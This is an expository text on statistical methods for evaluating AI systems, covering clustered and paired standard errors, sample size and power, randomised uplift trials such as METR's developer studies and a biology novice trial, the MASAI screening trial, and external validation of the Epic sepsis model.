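Suppose a team tests whether polite prompts work better than blunt ones by writing one of each and running both on 1,000 questions. Because the team has only one prompt of each kind, any difference in results could come from some other feature of those two prompts. Treating the 1,000 results per prompt as 1,000 independent tests of politeness is false replication, or pseudoreplication.

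Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, avoided this mistake in an August 2026 experiment on prompt formats. Two language models had to turn five short psychological theories into programs. The theories came either as connected prose or as instructions with labels such as "HOLD FIXED". The design had 16 blocks of two slots, and in each block one random bit decided which slot got the prose and which got the labelled instructions. Each slot contained ten calls, one for each combination of model and theory.

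That makes 320 calls but only 16 independent assignments, because a single bit set the format for all 20 calls in a block. Panossian therefore gives the effective sample size as 16 and bases the test on the random assignment:

1. Calculate the difference between the two formats in each block, and average the 16 differences.
2. Suppose the format has no effect on any slot. The opposite random bit would then have reversed the sign of that block's difference and changed nothing else.
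3. Recalculate the average for all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible sets of bits.
4. The *p*-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the real one.

Panossian also calculated the scores under neutral labels and locked them before learning which slots had which format. The experiment did not support the hypothesis that labelled instructions make the two models write more similar programs. One main measure compared programs for the same theory with programs for different theories. It stayed between 47% and 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance and well below the 80% the plan required. Another moved in the predicted direction when Panossian tested the programs by changing two inputs at once, but the effect was too small under one of the two planned analyses.

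The right unit depends on the claim.

| Claim | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| Model A answers questions like these better than model B | The question, or the passage if several questions share one |
| One style of prompt works better than another | The prompt |
| One training method works better than another | The training run |

Testing one trained model on a million questions therefore does not show that its training method would work again.

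### Related questions and small benchmarks

When several questions share a passage, the evaluator can keep all the results and calculate a clustered standard error with the formula Miller gives. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up these deviations within each passage, squares each total and adds up the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of questions. If a model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, the totals are large and so is the standard error.

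Miller found the threefold increase in standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so the questions were only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

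Both formulas assume a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks and found that, with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious when a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, because the ordinary standard error is then zero, which implies certainty. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an alternative that most statistical software provides, runs from 84% to 100%.

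Clustered intervals were also too narrow in these simulations when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage. However, the simulated data followed that model's assumptions, so the model may do less well on real benchmarks.

Evaluators can also check their whole procedure by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. If these comparisons produce significant differences much more often than the chosen error rate allows, something is wrong with the standard error or the test conditions.

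### Why both models should answer the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can analyse the difference on each question, which is called a paired comparison. In the invented data below, model A gets 71.5% right and model B gets 68.5%.

| 1,000 questions (invented data) | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 600 | 115 | 715 |
| A wrong | 85 | 200 | 285 |
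| Total | 685 | 315 | 1,000 |

The 800 questions that both models got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. The gap of 3 points comes entirely from the other 200. Its standard error is

√((share of questions on which they disagree − gap²) / *n*) = √((0.20 − 0.03²) / 1,000) = 1.4 points

The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. If the models had scored the same percentages on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the interval would run from −1.0 to 7.0, which includes zero. Pairing removes the chance that one model gets an easier set.

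The gain from pairing depends on how often the models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one model. At 70% accuracy the variance is 0.21, which means that two models of nearly equal accuracy disagree on about 21% of questions. Similar models, such as two versions of the same model, may disagree less.

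### How many questions a comparison needs

Before running a test, the evaluator should decide what gap would matter and how likely the test should be to detect it. That probability is the test's power. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that two equally good models will appear to differ in 5% of tests. The number of questions is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *d*²

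where *d* is the gap and *v* is the variance of the difference on one question. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If two models differ by 3 points and disagree on 20% of questions, *v* is 0.20 − 0.03² = 0.199, and *n* is about 1,730. If the models answer separate sets of questions and their accuracy is about 70%, *v* is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and each model needs about 3,660 questions. The table also gives the smallest gap that a 200-question benchmark can detect with 80% power.

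| Design | Questions to detect 3 points | Gap that 200 questions can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 10% disagreement | 860 | 6 points |
| Same questions, 20% disagreement | 1,730 | 9 points |
| Same questions, 30% disagreement | 2,610 | 11 points |
| Separate questions | 3,660 for each model | 13 points, with 200 for each model |

These figures assume independent questions. If questions come in groups, the evaluator should multiply the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error of the difference to the ordinary one.

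A small benchmark can also exaggerate the gaps it detects. Suppose the true gap is 3 points and the models disagree on 20% of 200 questions. The test then has only about a 16% chance of a significant result. The observed gap must be at least 6.2 points to be significant, so any significant gap in the right direction will be more than twice the true gap.

If writing more questions is too expensive, the evaluator can run each model several times per question and average the results, which reduces the within-question variance. In Miller's 198-question example, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 points in a paired test, and 2 to 4 points in a paired test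 with averaging.

Comparing many models raises the number of false positives. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, of which about two can be expected to differ significantly by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this across all pairs and also calculates clustered standard errors and power.

A result that isn't significant does not show that two models are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of equality, the evaluator needs to set a margin in advance and show that the gap lies within it. Gringras set a margin of 2 points. ReAct, a scaffold that lets a model reason and use tools in a loop, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but reliably within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter on average.

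### Rankings that changed with the test conditions

Even with a large sample, a ranking can change when the evaluator asks or grades the questions differently. Gringras gave five models the same sycophancy questions in two forms. GPT-5.2 came first when the questions were multiple-choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first when the models answered in their own words. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the grader. The samples were also small, averaging about 44 answers per model, benchmark and condition, so chance may explain part of the change in order.

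The scoring rule alone could also change the findings. In the main study, Gringras compared the judge's verdicts with those of a simple classifier that looks for keywords typical of refusals. Using the classifier instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Messing cites two similar cases from other research. On MMLU, slightly reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. The second case mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, so first place meant little.

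The usual standard error covers none of this variation, because it treats the prompt and the judge as fixed. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that allowed for other reasonable prompts and judges. Using several prompts and judges closes this gap, whereas adding questions does not. For the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

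## Running randomised trials with people who use AI

Many decisions depend on what people achieve with an AI system, which a benchmark score cannot measure. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on trial design from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. A beginner might still gain little from such a model if they don't know what to ask, can't recognise a wrong answer, or lack the manual skill to follow a right one.

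A randomised trial directly measures its estimand, the effect of access to AI on people's work. Researchers randomly assign who may use the AI, then compare how the groups perform. These trials are often called "uplift studies", although the effect can also be negative.

### Decisions to make before the trial

Suppose the city from the earlier examples is considering giving an AI assistant to the officers who answer residents' letters. It could toss a coin for each letter, each officer or each office to decide whether the assistant is used. Tossing for each letter gives a precise result with few officers, because every officer works both with and without the assistant. But officers may apply what they learn from the assistant to letters they answer alone, which makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Tossing once for each officer reduces this problem but requires more officers, because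 some are much faster than others. If officers in the same office share answers, it is safer to toss once for the whole office.

The comparison group should have whatever people would use without the AI. For the officers, that means their usual manuals and search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines discussed below, also recommends the same screen layout for both groups, so that a better interface is not mistaken for better AI.

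Researchers can easily go wrong when choosing a trial's primary outcome, the one result on which its main conclusion rests. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, with about five in a typical study. If an assistant has no effect and a study tests five unrelated measures at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant.

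Some outcomes can also improve without any real gain. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, which found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, warn that such counts can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. They recommend defining each task before deciding whether the developer may use AI.

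Preregistration means publishing the primary outcome, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. It lets readers see whether the researchers changed the outcome after looking at the results, but only if the final report lists every departure from the plan.

Some participants will not comply with their assignment. Officers with access may ignore the assistant, and officers without it may open a chatbot on their phones. The main analysis should still compare the groups as assigned, which clinical researchers call intention to treat. In an invented example, officers without access answer 40 letters a week and those with access answer 43, but only 60% of the second group use the assistant. The effect of access is 3 letters a week. If access makes no difference to officers who don't use the assistant, and nobody in the comparison group uses it, the effect on users is 3/0.6, or 5 letters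 a week. Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because officers who take up a new tool may already be faster.

Dropout can also bias the comparison, just as discarding crashed runs biased the earlier comparison of two invented agents. Researchers should, where possible, keep collecting results from people who stop taking part, and they should report how many left each group and why.

The guidelines also recommend keeping the model version fixed. A trial that lets people use the latest tools is closer to normal use, but its result describes a mixture of systems that nobody can test again.

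### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, recruited 16 developers of large open-source software projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described a real piece of work that the project needed.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
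3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.
4. They did the work, usually recording their screen, and reported the time it took, including changes requested by reviewers.

Developers who were allowed AI could use any tool or none, so the trial estimated the effect of being allowed to use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The analysis adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty to reduce noise.

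Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers knew which condition they were in and timed themselves, so their beliefs could have influenced the results. However, they thought AI was saving them time, so any resulting bias would more likely hide a slowdown than create one.

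Random assignment supports a conclusion about these developers and their tasks, but generalising to other developers relies on a sample of only 16 people. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers knew them very well. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers using AI were 56% faster, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Becker and colleagues say that their result does not show that AI is unhelpful in other settings, or that later models would slow the same developers down.

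### Tasks that developers kept out of the second study

METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. But METR judged the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

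Some developers refused to join the study. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

The table shows what withholding does to the result. It assumes that every task would take the same time without AI.

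| Tasks (invented data) | Time saved by AI | All tasks | Submitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Well suited to AI | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| Average saving | | 30% | 22.5% |

The developers in this example withhold half of the tasks that suit AI best, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 22.5%. The comparison is still fair for the 80 tasks they submitted, because they withheld the others before the coin toss, but it is a mistake to apply the result to all 100.

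A researcher who knew that half of these tasks were missing could count each submitted one twice and get back to 30%, provided the missing tasks resembled the submitted ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, makes a similar adjustment for missing tasks and developers, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so 20% shows how much selection might matter and is not a best guess.

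Other problems arose after randomisation and could bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks only when AI is forbidden, the remaining tasks in that group are easier, and AI looks less useful than it is. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

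METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. The selection of tasks and developers supports this, but the direction of the timing errors is less clear. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so the time comparison was not always between work of equal quality.

### METR's alternatives and what they have found

METR listed six other ways to study the question.

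| Alternative | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps better paid | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Says little about long projects |
| Assigning developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse to join, and the result is less precise |
| Giving everyone a fixed task | Participants cannot choose the work | The task may be unlike their own work |
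| Observing normal work | Covers many people and projects | Chance did not decide who used AI |
| Questionnaires | Quick and cheap | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
| Testing AI agents alone | Needs no participants | Does not measure what people gain |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of the third design from November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group reached the Opus group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

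Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for not taking part. But the study therefore estimates only the gain from a newer model over an older one, on a single task, and doesn't measure the gain from using AI over working without it.

The observational results all suggest large gains, but each depends on an assumption that a trial would not need. METR (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much, the kind of assumption Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid.

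Another method estimates how long the work in an AI transcript would have taken a person. METR (2026), a February analysis of transcripts from seven METR staff, used a language model to make these estimates, with only 34 known times to check them against. The transcripts also left out work done without AI, so the estimated saving was probably too large. Epoch AI, a research group that has applied a similar method to a public software project, notes that some AI-written code would not have been worth writing by hand, so counting those hours as saved overstates the gain.

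In METR's questionnaire, published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The study had no comparison group, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of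 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These results make it likely that AI now speeds up much software work, as METR believes. They measure different things (time, code, value or the pace of model improvement), so they cannot be averaged into one figure. Randomising between models on fixed tasks seems the most promising of these designs, because it keeps the protection of random assignment and nobody has to give up AI.

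### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site that tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that matters for biosecurity. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

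Much of the design was meant to keep the two groups comparable. Everyone had four hours of training in language models before the random assignment, so the training could not favour one group. The researchers blocked language models on the comparison group's computers, and only four people in that group later reported using AI for help. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which group was which.

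The trial's baseline surveys took place in the fifth session, although under the later guidelines researchers should collect baseline data before assignment. The timing can't have changed anyone's education, but it could have affected answers about attitudes to AI.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign of a benefit on this outcome, but the result is compatible with anything from a large fall in the success rate to more than a doubling.

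The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. To have 80% power to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 317 people

This is the previous section's formula for separate groups, with a different variance for each group. With about 77 people in each group, the same approximation gives only a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The trial could have detected the difference reliably only if the success rate with language models had reached about 22%.

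For one of the individual tasks, the result depended on the choice of analysis. In the full analysis, which kept all 153 people in their assigned groups, 68.8% of the language-model group completed the task, against 55.3% of the others (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). The second *p*-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the result is suggestive at best because the analysis excludes people based on something that happened after assignment. It is also one of several secondary results, and the test was one-sided, which roughly halves the *p*-value.

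After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes sense when each task has few successes, but this analysis was post hoc and assumes that the effect on one task is informative about the effect on another. A new trial that preregistered the model and tested its prediction would give the estimate much more weight.

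Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants with language models became less convinced that the models had helped. Like the developers' estimates, this is a reason not to use participants' opinions as a primary outcome.

### MASAI: a trial with a patient outcome

Better performance by doctors is useful only if patients benefit, and few AI trials have followed patients long enough to find out. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, randomised 105,934 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 had two readers. The trial therefore tested the whole screening process, including how radiologists responded to the scores.

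The protocol for MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, defined three analyses. The first was a safety check on 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In that analysis, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 when all participants were included. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

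Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Any dangerous cancers that AI-supported reading missed should appear in this count.

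HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Only 19 women were missing from the analysis. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and it did.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The 95% interval for the rate ratio, calculated simply from these counts, is about 0.65 to 1.18, which includes no difference. Detecting a true reduction of this size with 80% power would take about 590,000 women in each group. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but these are a subset with even fewer cases.

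Non-inferiority is enough to support the change here because the AI-supported method cuts the reading work by nearly half. It is still unknown whether the method prevents deaths from breast cancer, since interval cancers are an earlier outcome than death.

### A stricter threshold or a richer description

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents in a young field and researchers have many opportunities to pick a favourable analysis. Direct replications and very large preregistered trials could use a less strict threshold.

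A strict threshold requires about 70% more participants for the same power, so detecting a doubling in the Active Site trial would take about 540 people per group instead of 317. METR's first trial would not have met it, since its interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.03. Under the guidelines, researchers would describe such a result as "suggestive", which seems fair, and still report the estimate and interval.

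The *p* < 0.005 threshold is less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe, because it protects against false alarms when a missed danger may be the worse error. If language models doubled the success rate, a trial of Active Site's size would reach the threshold only about 8% of the time. For such decisions, the upper end of the interval is more useful than a finding of "no significant effect". The guidelines recommend equivalence tests, which use the interval in this way, for claims that an effect is small or absent.

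A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States wants to abandon hypothesis tests in this area. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's pilot with ten staff who had never worked in a laboratory. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet-only group completed the work at the first attempt. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time.

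With so few people, the result also depends on which outcome the reader picks. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed every stage, but the final check confirmed the intended product for only three people with ChatGPT and two without it. Staff had also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results combine the effects of AI and expert help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI and where they go wrong. In an early version of the study, a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, a problem that a pass rate would not have revealed.

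But variation between people is a reason to randomise and recruit more of them. Detailed notes on five people with AI can show how they succeeded or failed, but not how many would have done so without it. The team's own rule of thumb for sample size can also leave a trial too small. If the people of concern have a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after a failure, the team suggests about 100 participants with AI, to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

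Active Site preregistered a primary outcome and also tracked 22 steps within the tasks. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of them. This suggests where the models helped, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at each step and must pass one to reach the next.

The paper reports that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research, and it advises expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or make policy. The requirements are also demanding for a small team, and the paper offers no reduced version. A team that can't meet them all could start with those that take little effort, such as naming one primary outcome, registering the plan and analysing all participants in the groups they were assigned to.

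### When models change faster than trials finish

The most common practical objection is that a trial's result is out of date by the time it appears. Four new frontier models were launched while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR's post on the trial's lessons. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. AI companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also conclude that trials are not feasible for every release.

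METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. Each trial would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted. Adding another model to a trial is easy to organise once the participants are there, as the post says, but each extra group either needs more people or leaves fewer in the others. The Active Site groups were already too small.

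Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a large trial identifies the points where AI helps or misleads people and researchers turn those points into a benchmark. The benchmark would be quick to run on new models, but it would become less reliable as people learn to use AI differently. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them find mistakes. A trial measures the model and its users together, so its result can become outdated even if the model stays the same.

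In medicine, developers can test a new version of a system on stored cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the software used in MASAI with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). This is some reassurance that the update did not harm detection, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, which was part of what MASAI tested.

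Some results stay useful longer than others. The Active Site trial gave a first estimate of how often novices succeed without language models, which had been disputed. Later trials can use this estimate for planning, but they will still need their own comparison groups because ordinary internet access is changing. Search engines now often include AI answers, and METR allowed these even in tasks where it had otherwise forbidden AI.

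Periodic trials can guide only decisions that can be revised, a limit the METR post acknowledges. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, and a few months of added risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw them, whatever a later trial finds.

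## Validating a system where it will be used

A trial or benchmark measures how a system performed on particular cases, in one setting and period. The next hospital or office to install it will have different cases, equipment and habits. External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. It shows how much of the measured performance carries over.

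### Why a sound test can mislead elsewhere

In an invented example, a model reads scans for signs of a disease. It finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones at every hospital.

| Where the model is tested (invented data) | Severe | Mild | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist centre | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% |
| Local clinic | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67% |

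A test at the specialist centre could be free of leakage, include thousands of patients and still give a figure 21 points too high for the clinic. Researchers call the makeup of the patients the case mix, and they use the term spectrum bias for the error that comes from testing on an unsuitable mix. The choice of patients without the disease also affects the result, because a model will usually raise fewer false alarms among healthy volunteers than among people who have similar symptoms from another cause.

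A clinic that records severity can work out in advance that it should expect about 67%. Suppose it then tests 200 patients with the disease and the model finds only 55% of them. The standard error is about 3.3 points, so neither chance nor the share of severe cases is a plausible explanation. The clinic should then look for other differences:

- **Equipment.** Its scanner may produce images with a different contrast.
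- **Labelling practice.** The centre may have confirmed each case with a biopsy, while the clinic relies on a radiologist's report.
- **Time.** Treatments, patients and the disease itself may have changed since the developer collected the data.
- **Users' behaviour.** Doctors may now order scans earlier, when there is less to see.

### The steps of an external validation

1. Freeze the whole system, including the software that prepares the data and the score at which it raises an alert. If the supplier adapts the model to each hospital, it should do so on older local records before the test begins.
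2. Collect cases from new sites and a later period. Taking every eligible patient in turn prevents anyone from choosing the clear-cut ones.
3. Fix the definition of the outcome, and have people decide each outcome without seeing the model's score.
4. Check discrimination and calibration, both explained below.
5. Keep measuring after the system goes into use.

The size of the study depends largely on how many people with the disease it must include. Estimating a detection rate of 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 people with the disease. If 3.3% of patients develop it, the hospital must follow about 11,000 patients to find that many.

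Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and ROC-AUC measures it. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the disease occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the disease. Halving all of that model's predictions would make it underestimate risk but leave its ROC-AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

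*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports a test of a Dutch model for recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 440 patients from a teaching hospital. A simplified version of the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.80, but 163 of the patients had sepsis, 1.4 times as many as the model predicted. A doctor who relied on the predicted risks would have underestimated the danger. At a second hospital the ROC-AUC was 0.70, although the two hospitals' data used different definitions of sepsis.

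Calibration can fail just because a disease is rarer in the new place. Suppose a model is well calibrated where 10% of patients have the disease, and a hospital uses it where 5% do. The odds of disease fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so the hospital should multiply each patient's predicted odds by 9/19. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 32%. This correction needs only the local rate of disease, but it assumes that patients with the disease have the same mix of features in both places, and that patients without it do too. The assumption would fail if, for example, the disease were more severe in one place than the other.

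### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

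Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection has some merit for the count of missed patients, because a lower alert threshold would have caught more of them, but less for the ROC-AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

Epic and the Michigan team also measured different outcomes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

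Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion, even though it is then too late to warn them.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of ROC-AUC at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis put the average at 0.65 and attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. Because the results differ so much, the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

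Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own past records. By August 2025, it was used by 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version in live use on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had adapted it first. The table shows the results, with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

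| Health system | ROC-AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Alert score needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60% | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the new version roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But copying another site's alert score can be risky. With Emory's score of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

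Case mix probably explains part of the variation. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, and the model did worst at the two sites where the fewest cases began in the emergency department. Those two sites were also specialist centres with more complex patients, and four sites are too few to separate the two explanations.

The 60% also leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

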